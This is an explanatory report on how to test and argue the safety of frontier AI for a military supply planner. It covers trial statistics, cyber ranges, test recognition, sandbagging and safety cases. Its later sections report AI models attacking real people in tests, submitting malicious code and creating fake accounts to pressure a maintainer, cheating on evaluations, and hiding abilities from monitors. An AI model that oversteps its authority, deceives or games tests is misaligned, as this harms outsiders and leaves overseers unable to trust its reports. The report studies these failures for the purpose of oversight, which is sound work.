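Few people would expect a new model to fail every time, and a handful of trials would rule that out. In a related example, Littlewood and colleagues also allowed for a 1% doubt about the old system's failure rate. Ten trials of the new system without a failure lowered its worst-case rate from 0.11 to about 0.005, and 1,000 lowered it to 0.00104. Further trials could not bring it below 0.001, because the assessor had never claimed that either system might be better than that. A modest test of the new system therefore removes most of the increase in the worst-case rate caused by doubt.

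More experience with the old system is a poor substitute for testing the new one. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) assumed that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however good the old one turns out to be. Even then, if nobody has tested the new version, an endless clean record for the old one cannot raise the guaranteed confidence in the new one above the confidence that it is no worse. Suppose such a record shows that the old planner fails at most once in 10,000 orders, and the commander wants 95% confidence that the new one fails less than once in 1,000. By their formula, staff who are 90% sure that the new planner is no worse need about 830 trials without a failure. If they are only 50% sure, they need about 3,300, slightly more than the 3/n rule requires for a system with no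 predecessor.

The argument therefore depends on the reason for believing that the new system is no worse. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, compared several such reasons. A strong one is that engineers kept the old system and added an independent safety check, so the new system should fail only where the old one would also have failed. A weaker one is that the developer used better methods to build a replacement. Those methods may improve such products in general, but this particular replacement could still be worse. Under some versions of the weaker claim, a very long clean record for the old system can reduce confidence in the new one, because an excellent predecessor is harder to match.

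With a new frontier model, evaluators usually have only the weaker ground. Its developer has trained a different set of weights, and the model may fail on requests that the old one handled easily. Higher test scores show better performance, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn that a change that improves performance does not necessarily improve safety. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues argue, with some justification, that this is too strict for small changes, but replacing the whole model is a large one.

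### Where real trials break the assumptions

The same reasoning applies when a system stays the same and its surroundings change. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. The unit's good record showed only how it behaved on the earlier rocket. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which made a number too large for the software to store, and the rocket exploded on its first flight in 1996.

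For the headquarters, the equivalent would be a trial on peacetime requests. Suppose the planner never makes a serious error when incoming reports are true, but makes one in 50 orders when a report is false. If only 30 of the 3,000 past requests in a trial involve false reports, the planner has about a 55% chance of completing the trial without a serious error. The staff would then conclude that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but in a war where half of the orders involved false reports, the rate would be 1 in 100. The staff could avoid this mistake by testing hard cases in the proportion they expect in war, if they can guess it, or by setting a separate error limit for each kind of condition.

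Trials are also rarely independent. Testers might write 300 scenarios and make 100 variations of each, with different names and quantities, to produce 30,000 test requests. If the planner tends to get every variation of a scenario right or every one wrong, the test is closer to 300 independent trials than 30,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that an assessor who doubts independence should at first gain confidence from a clean run but may eventually lose it as the run continues. A long spell of easy conditions could also explain a very long clean run.

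An enemy breaks the assumptions more thoroughly by deliberately looking for failures. If one possible report in a million would make the planner send fuel to the wrong place, 30,000 random trials have only about a 3% chance of including such a report. An enemy who discovers it can send it every day. The failure rate then depends on the enemy's skill and effort, and 3/n is almost no guide to it. Testers therefore have to attack the system themselves, which is called red-teaming. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is safe, because the enemy may be more inventive than the testers. The model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

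Finally, all these calculations assume that the officers who mark the trial can tell a failure from a success. If they notice only half of the planner's serious errors, 30,000 apparently clean trials support a limit of 2 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. If they consistently overlook one kind of error, the trial gives no limit for that kind. Interventions also cause a problem, because when an officer stops a fuel convoy, nobody sees whether the order would have done harm. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with driverless cars. A safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts must reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

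Records should also show the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one. As long as the monitor had not failed, records showing only that it had succeeded supported the same conclusions as detailed ones. After a single failure, the conclusions could differ greatly. In one case, an assessor who took the types of failure into account needed about a thousand times more failure-free operation to regain 95% confidence than one who did not, and in another case no amount was enough. These results hold only until the next major software update or change of environment.

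### The Epic sepsis model

A medical case shows that several of these problems can occur together. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American health-records company, sold a model that gave each hospital patient a regularly updated sepsis risk score. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This figure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

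*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model at Michigan Medicine, a university health system that had not helped to develop it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and used only the scores from before sepsis began. The area under the curve was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. In 183 of the sepsis cases (7%), the model did identify sepsis that clinicians had not treated promptly.

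Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. This is a fair point about the size of the gap, but in making it Epic also conceded that its figures did not apply to a hospital where the model had not been tuned. Results from one health system also cannot show how the model performed everywhere. In a 2023 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Lyons and colleagues reported areas under the curve from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in a single network, so even these hospitals could not rely on each other's results.

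Part of the trouble was that a model can look accurate by raising its score after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, when the score may tell the doctor nothing new. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this using about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. When they used only the scores from before treatment began, the area under the curve fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Epic had changed the model before the study was published. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

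The Michigan team found the problem without new technology. They had the hospital's records, a definition of sepsis that did not come from the supplier, and permission to publish. A military unit could run a similar test on its past supply orders, but it would have few wartime cases.

### Defence test guidance and benchmarks

The Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models is not due until June 2027, but testers already have guidance. DoD Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing of AI. The department's chief AI office divides testing into tests of the model alone, the model inside its system, the system with its users, and the whole in operational conditions. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 also requires evidence that a system works in realistic conditions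 against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures. The directive does not specify how many trials are enough, so programme staff and testers must decide that for each weapon.

Benchmarks mainly test the model alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed scoring. Because every model is given the same tasks, a buyer can compare suppliers cheaply and repeat the test whenever a model changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. A pilot with the company Scale AI, which began in February 2024, was a first step, but according to the memo such efforts are too narrow and depend too much on vendors.

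In its memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon require suppliers to take part in benchmarking before it awards a contract, and that testers repeat the benchmarks once a system is in use. The tasks would reflect particular missions and regions, including degraded conditions and attempts at manipulation, and some would measure people and AI working together. The Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would carry out red-teaming, using classified threat information that suppliers lack. A central repository would hold the benchmarks and results. The Federation recommends adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, and acknowledges that there is no agreement yet on how often to retest a model in use.

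These proposals would address several of the weaknesses above, particularly unrealistic conditions and passive test environments, but testers would still need many questions to show that a model's error rate is low. A model that answered all 1,000 questions in a benchmark correctly would have shown an error rate below about 3 in 1,000, and only on questions like those. The commander's limit is a third of that. Scores also become less informative if the questions leak into a model's training data, so testers need to keep writing new ones. Benchmarks are therefore much more useful for ruling out poor models than for approving a good one for a particular job.

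The repository may be the most useful part of the plan, because it could let units pool their evidence. If 30 headquarters each graded 100 of the planner's orders, they would have the 3,000 trials that none could easily manage alone. They would have to use the same model with the same tools and permissions, and agree on what counts as a serious error. They would also have to record their results, but *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including lessons about what testing to require in a contract. All four agreed to start doing so.

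## Assessing abilities and behaviour that have no precedent

A trial of 3,000 fuel orders can show roughly how often the supply planner gets fuel orders wrong. It cannot show whether the planner could break into another unit's stores database, or whether it would try to when its own depot ran short, because the trial covers neither. A much more capable model may have abilities and habits that no earlier system had, and the staff need some estimate of them before there is any record to consult. They have five main methods:

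| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Earlier models' scores on the same tests | A predicted score, or a date by which models should reach one |
| Elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do) | The model, with the best tools, prompts and computing budget the testers can supply | The best performance they managed to get |
| Simulation | A replica of the place where the system would work | A record of what the system did there |
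| Expert red team | Specialists' time, knowledge and access to the system | The weaknesses they found and their opinion of how serious these are |
| Comparison with past technologies | The history of something similar | Likely kinds of failure, and occasionally a rough frequency |

The best recent evidence on these methods comes from tests of models' hacking ability, because testers have measured it repeatedly and it improved very quickly in 2026.

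### Extending the trend from earlier models

Extrapolation fails most simply when progress speeds up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate implies eightfold growth and the second about 34-fold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the projections.

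In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Someone extending that trend would have expected Mythos Preview's April score in about November, and any defences timed for November would have been late.

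The seven months apply mainly to the skill of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found much less clear evidence of a jump in the ability to discover flaws. In May, shortly after Anthropic released the model to selected organisations to secure their software, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the rise may partly reflect greater search effort.

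Some early comparisons also caused confusion because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so any difference in ability could not show in the results. A buyer who reads that two models are equal should check which versions the testers used and whether the scores were near the maximum.

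These are all errors of timing, in which an ability that assessors were already tracking arrived sooner than they expected. Errors of kind, in which a model does something that nobody was measuring, are worse. A graph of the planner's accuracy in choosing routes might predict next year's accuracy quite well, but it doesn't show whether next year's planner will forge a request in another officer's name to get the fuel it needs. Assessors can allow for errors of timing by widening their margins and retesting more often. Neither helps much with errors of kind. To catch those, someone has to watch what the model does when it is free to choose its own methods.

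### Finding out how much a model can do

Extrapolation also depends on accurate earlier scores, and a model's score depends heavily on how testers set up the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize foundation. Even at its maximum reasoning level, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a different connection, called a Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

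Elicitation gives a lower limit on a model's ability, because someone with better tools or more money may get more out of it. AISI has found that raising the cap on computing power changes a model's measured ability and how fast the whole field appears to be improving. Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score may include tasks that a model passed by cheating.

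The right test setup depends on what the headquarters wants to learn. To find out whether the planner would be useful, it should test the planner with the tools and time its own officers will have, even if a laboratory could get better results. To find out whether the planner could be dangerous, it should use the most capable setup that a determined enemy might build or that the planner might create using its own permissions. Staff who use one score for both purposes will probably expect too much help from the planner or prepare for too little harm.

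### Simulation and the Zero Energy test

Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data. These are cheap and easy to score. However, they are less complex than real networks and seldom include the monitoring defenders use (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many connected machines.

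In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network. Quinn reported that AISI could not yet say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) answered that question for OpenAI's next models. It describes AISI's hardest range so far, a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

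*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer. The models' behaviour was a smaller surprise. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

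The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had the cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network, and in 15 hours an alert security team might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. AISI still considers that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both models. The results are strong evidence that good configuration alone will not keep such a model out, although 12 successes in 12 runs rule out only success rates below about 78% at the 95% confidence level.

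Smooth improvement can produce an apparent break in the trend, such as the jump from never to always. If a break-in takes 20 steps in a row and the attacker gets only one try at each, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the whole attack about once in 87 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds two times in three. A test that counts only complete attacks would show almost no success and then a leap. The improvement looks more gradual in a test of the same two generations by an outside company, Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Counting how many steps a model completes before it fails gives earlier warning than a pass-or-fail score, and a headquarters could score its planner in the same way.

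### Experts and past technologies

Experts can notice things that no fixed test would score, but their verdicts depend on what they were examining. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools, after it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Both opinions, which Epoch AI collected, could easily be right, since several other AI tools had reportedly already checked curl's code. The headquarters should therefore be wary of a glowing report from another unit whose supply network is simpler, or has had less scrutiny, than its own.

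A red team also tends to look for failures its members understand. Supply officers would spot a fuel order that makes no sense, and a deception specialist would know how to forge a convincing report, but neither would necessarily think to check whether the planner could give itself access to another unit's account. The team needs someone who knows how models misuse software, and the headquarters probably has nobody with that knowledge.

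Comparing an AI system with a past technology takes the least effort of any assessment method, but it also provides the weakest evidence. If staff think of the planner as route-finding software, they will check for old maps and wrong distances. If they compare it to a new supply officer, they will also check whether it exceeds its authority when a deadline is close. Both comparisons suggest useful tests, but neither gives a failure rate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes attempts to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. It also points out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and assume a system with a narrow job. A frontier model's abilities vary with its prompts, tools and connections, so a borrowed method may miss abilities that appear only when somebody adds a tool.

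### The July 2026 test incident

The staff also need to know what a model will do with its abilities. In July 2026 AISI set several models a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did this in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice at the time, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off.

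In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer was not involved in the test, but in its written reasoning the model treated the people it was targeting as simulated characters.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5's attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.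 With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that an attack would do real harm. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three, all Anthropic's. Even so, the experiment suggests that interviewing a system is an unreliable way to assess how it will behave. The planner might correctly tell an officer that it may not draw on another unit's fuel, and then do so six hours into a difficult task.

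Reading the model's reasoning does not fully solve this. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same files. Every reason the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks caused it, but they had little information about the training. An automated monitor that reads such a reason may accept it. Anthropic concluded that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident.

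Anthropic called the July conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company and AISI agreed terms that let a few researchers from each study the unredacted records of the test. Each then published its own analysis, so readers could at least compare the two.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested whether the incident was a one-off. They gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

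| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason models gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
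| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom, for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, deserve different amounts of trust. Opus 5.5 mostly did not attack because its reasoning treated an attack as wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly did not because an attack looked too hard. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might find an attack easier, and the rates for OpenAI's next two models were 7% and 32%.

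OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. For *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results can be true, but a buyer who had seen only one test would have chosen the wrong model for the scenarios in the other.

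### When a model recognises a test

Test recognition, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes all these rates harder to interpret. A model that infers its surroundings are simulated may attack where it would otherwise hold back, in which case the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves better than it would in real use, as it may when it infers that someone is checking its conduct.

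In 89% of runs in the AISI study, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overestimate how often it would attack a real network. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

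Even how often the model recognises a test of its conduct is uncertain. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included that purpose. The 2% figure covers only what the model wrote while working, and the 45% figure may include guesses that the question prompted.

Suppose the planner oversteps its authority in one run in 20 when it takes the work to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the headquarters staff will see a violation in only one test run in 200. For the same reason, 3,000 clean test runs would provide only as much evidence as about 300 runs that the planner took to be real, and the upper limit on the failure rate in real work would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. In practice nobody knows what share of tests the planner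 recognises, so the staff cannot simply correct for it.

Making tests more realistic is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described a test in which an AI agent in a sealed environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken precautions against this. A military test network would have its own giveaways, such as invented unit names or a supply database that shows no losses.

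A model can also mistake real work for a test, which may be the more dangerous error for armed forces, because they run exercises on the same kinds of system they use in operations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as unreal. This advice seems right for an AI planner, because an officer could not safely rely on its good conduct if that depended on it correctly guessing whether a convoy was real.

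Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would undermine tests of ability in the same way. A model might answer questions wrongly on purpose so that its developer or user underestimates it. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to hide their ability, and another team tried ten methods of finding them but could not reliably tell them from honest models. Further training on even a single correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Because the exercise tested detection methods on models trained to deceive, it does not provide an estimate of how often ordinary frontier models sandbag.

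### Testing conduct before operational testing

The Pentagon's principles already require AI to be reliable and governable. A reliable model dependably does what its designers intended and avoids undesirable actions. A governable one can be disengaged or deactivated by its users when it misbehaves. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes an order in which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could test for both. The memorandum draws on the experience of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo would presumably gain if governments required more such tests, but the July incident suggests that the proposal addresses a real gap.

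Before any test, the agency would write down what results it expects and what it would accept. During developmental testing, in a controlled environment, testers would check whether the model tries to disable oversight, copy itself elsewhere, sabotage a task, lie, underperform on purpose or gain access to restricted tools. Operational testing would begin only afterwards, with unclassified information, few permissions and little at stake, and testers would repeat the checks as they gradually raised the stakes. If worrying behaviour appeared, the model would go back to developmental testing. At the end, officials would compare the results with the agency's written expectations.

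For the supply planner, this would mean giving it an impossible delivery deadline on an isolated network, along with a password it had no permission to use, well before any officer tried the planner on a night shift. An ordinary trial would be unlikely to include that situation. The staff might agree beforehand that the planner must not use the password in any of 300 runs. If it did so twice, they could not then relax the standard on the grounds that its convoy plans were so good.

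Pistillo and Stix know of no test that can positively show a model to be reliable. They compare their checks to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone. They also point out that a model can follow its developer's rules and still act against its user, for instance if those rules conflict with a government's plans for intelligence gathering. A developer's assurance that its model is well aligned therefore does not establish that the model will do what a military user intends.

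The sequence has two weaknesses that recent evidence makes more serious. First, early tests take place in the most artificial surroundings, where a model can most easily tell it is being tested, so the results are least reliable when officials decide whether to let it near real work. Second, developmental tests can still do harm. AISI's July challenge reached a real programmer even though it was not an operational test. The controlled environment therefore has to be secure even if the model behaves as badly as the testers fear.

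If the developer retrains a model on the scenario it failed, the model may learn to leave that one password alone without becoming more likely to stay within limits in general. The testers should therefore keep some scenarios secret from the developer and use them only once, after the retraining. Pistillo and Stix suggest that agencies could write the checks into prototype agreements with AI companies now, without waiting for new official guidance, and award a production contract only to a company whose model has met the agreed results.

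## Building and challenging the safety argument

Test scores and red-team findings do not justify putting a system into use unless someone explains why they are enough evidence for that particular job. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, this explanation is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A sceptical commander can challenge specific steps in such an argument, which is hard to do with test results alone.

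### The parts of a safety case

A safety case should start with a top claim specific enough for a test to refute. The claim names the version of the system, the task, the users, the network and the period, and sets a limit on the harm. "The planner is safe" is too vague to test. The people writing the case then divide the top claim into sub-claims that together establish it, and attach evidence to each. They also write down why the evidence supports each sub-claim, because it often supports a slightly different one. For example, a sub-claim may cover wartime use when the trial used only peacetime requests.

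The safety argument also lists its assumptions, which are facts taken for granted that somebody has to keep true. In the four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, the testers assumed that the models had no internet connection. Checking the connection before each run would have shown whether this was true.

Finally, the people writing the safety case record their doubts about it. Safety cases are often criticised because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find supporting evidence. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reply that safety engineers have long had a remedy, which is to write "defeaters" into the case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, and the writers must either answer it or leave it visibly open.

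### A case for the supply planner

Suppose the headquarters wants to use its planner on a classified network, with an officer approving every order. The top claim might read:

> From 1 March to 31 August, supply officers at this headquarters can use version 1 of the planner on the classified supply network to propose fuel orders. An officer will approve or reject every order. At most one serious error per 1,000 orders will take effect, and the planner will not enter any system outside the supply database.

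Five sub-claims support it. The last column shows what happens to each if a supplier substitutes a much stronger model.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | With a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| A. The planner proposes fewer than four seriously wrong orders per 1,000 | Six serious errors in 3,000 past requests | Probably true, but staff must repeat the trial |
| B. Officers stop at least three-quarters of the wrong orders | Officers stopped 84 of 100 planted errors | Unknown |
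| C. The planner cannot get past its permissions | It failed all 50 break-in exercises on a copy of the network | Possibly false |
| D. The planner does not try to get past them | No attempt in 300 runs with an impossible deadline and a forbidden password | Unknown |
| E. No single mistake can empty the depot | The ordering software demands a second signature above 20,000 litres | True, as long as C is true |

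The case assumes that at most one incoming report in 100 is false, that officers have at least five minutes for each order, and that nobody changes the model, its tools or its permissions. It also records three doubts: the trial included few wartime requests, the officers may have been unusually alert because they knew it contained planted errors, and the planner may have recognised the password exercise as a test.

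Sub-claims A and B together produce the error limit. Six errors in 3,000 requests give a 95% upper limit of just under four per 1,000, and 84 catches out of 100 give a 95% lower limit of just over three-quarters. If four wrong orders per 1,000 requests reach the officers and they miss a quarter, one per 1,000 takes effect, which leaves no margin. Since either limit could be wrong, the staff can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

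The stronger model makes only two serious errors on the same 3,000 requests, which lowers the upper limit to about 2.1 per 1,000. Officers now need to stop only slightly more than half of the wrong orders to stay within the commander's limit. But the 84 errors they caught were all of the kind the old model makes. If they stop only two in five of the new model's errors, up to 1.3 per 1,000 could take effect, which exceeds the commander's limit even though the new model is a better planner. The staff could repeat the exercise with errors that the new model actually made, though collecting 100 of them might take a long time.

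The failure of C is more serious. The 50 failed break-ins showed that the old model was a poor attacker, but the staff took them as evidence that the network was strong. The stronger model might break in on its first attempt, even with every setting unchanged. It might then tamper with the ordering software, and the second signature in E would no longer protect the depot. Replacing the model can therefore undermine three sub-claims that looked independent.

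### Inability, safeguards and trust

Sub-claims C, D and E contain the main arguments that an AI system is safe: it is unable to cause the harm, safeguards prevent the harm, or it is trustworthy enough not to cause the harm even if it could. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes these three and adds a fourth, in which people defer to the judgement of other AI systems they have good reason to trust. Khlaaf and West object to letting "AI advisors" decide how much risk is acceptable, and a headquarters cannot use the fourth argument unless it already has a trustworthy AI adviser.

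Inability is the easiest of the three to support. If a model fails at simple hacking exercises even with good tools and plenty of time, testers can be fairly confident that it will not break into a hardened network. They don't need to know its motives, and it doesn't matter much whether it recognises the test, provided it isn't failing on purpose. But the support weakens with each increase in ability, and more testing can't restore it once the claim is false.

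Suppose the staff believe the old planner has a 5% chance of trying to get past its permissions during the six months, and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance of a break-in is then 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. The stronger model would succeed half the time, so to keep the overall risk the same, the chance that it tries would have to fall to 0.1%. Even if each test run were as informative as six months of real use, the staff would need about 3,000 runs without an attempt to support that figure, and they have 300, all with the old model. If tighter controls cut the stronger model's chance of success to 10%, they would need about 600. In either case, the runs would count as evidence only if the planner believed they were real.

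Evidence that safeguards work is harder to get than evidence that a model is unable to cause harm, because tests of safeguards depend on how hard the attacker tries. If the model is more capable than any before it, the testers may have no attacker as skilled as the model. Evidence that a model is trustworthy is harder still to get, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the developer's alignment benchmarks.

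### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's reports on its own models show this shift unusually well, because METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of the reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models had limited capabilities.

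By the following spring this support was weaker. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. But the model had reached the top of the scale on most tests of autonomous work, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

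Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company had kept for internal use. The section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is structured as a safety case, with eight numbered claims, sub-claims and a list of limitations. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

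The first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim. Anthropic had not seen severe, pervasive misalignment in its models and inferred that there was probably none, which follows only if the models could not have hidden it. The case for trusting the models therefore rests partly on their inability to deceive, and like other arguments from inability, it will weaken as models improve.

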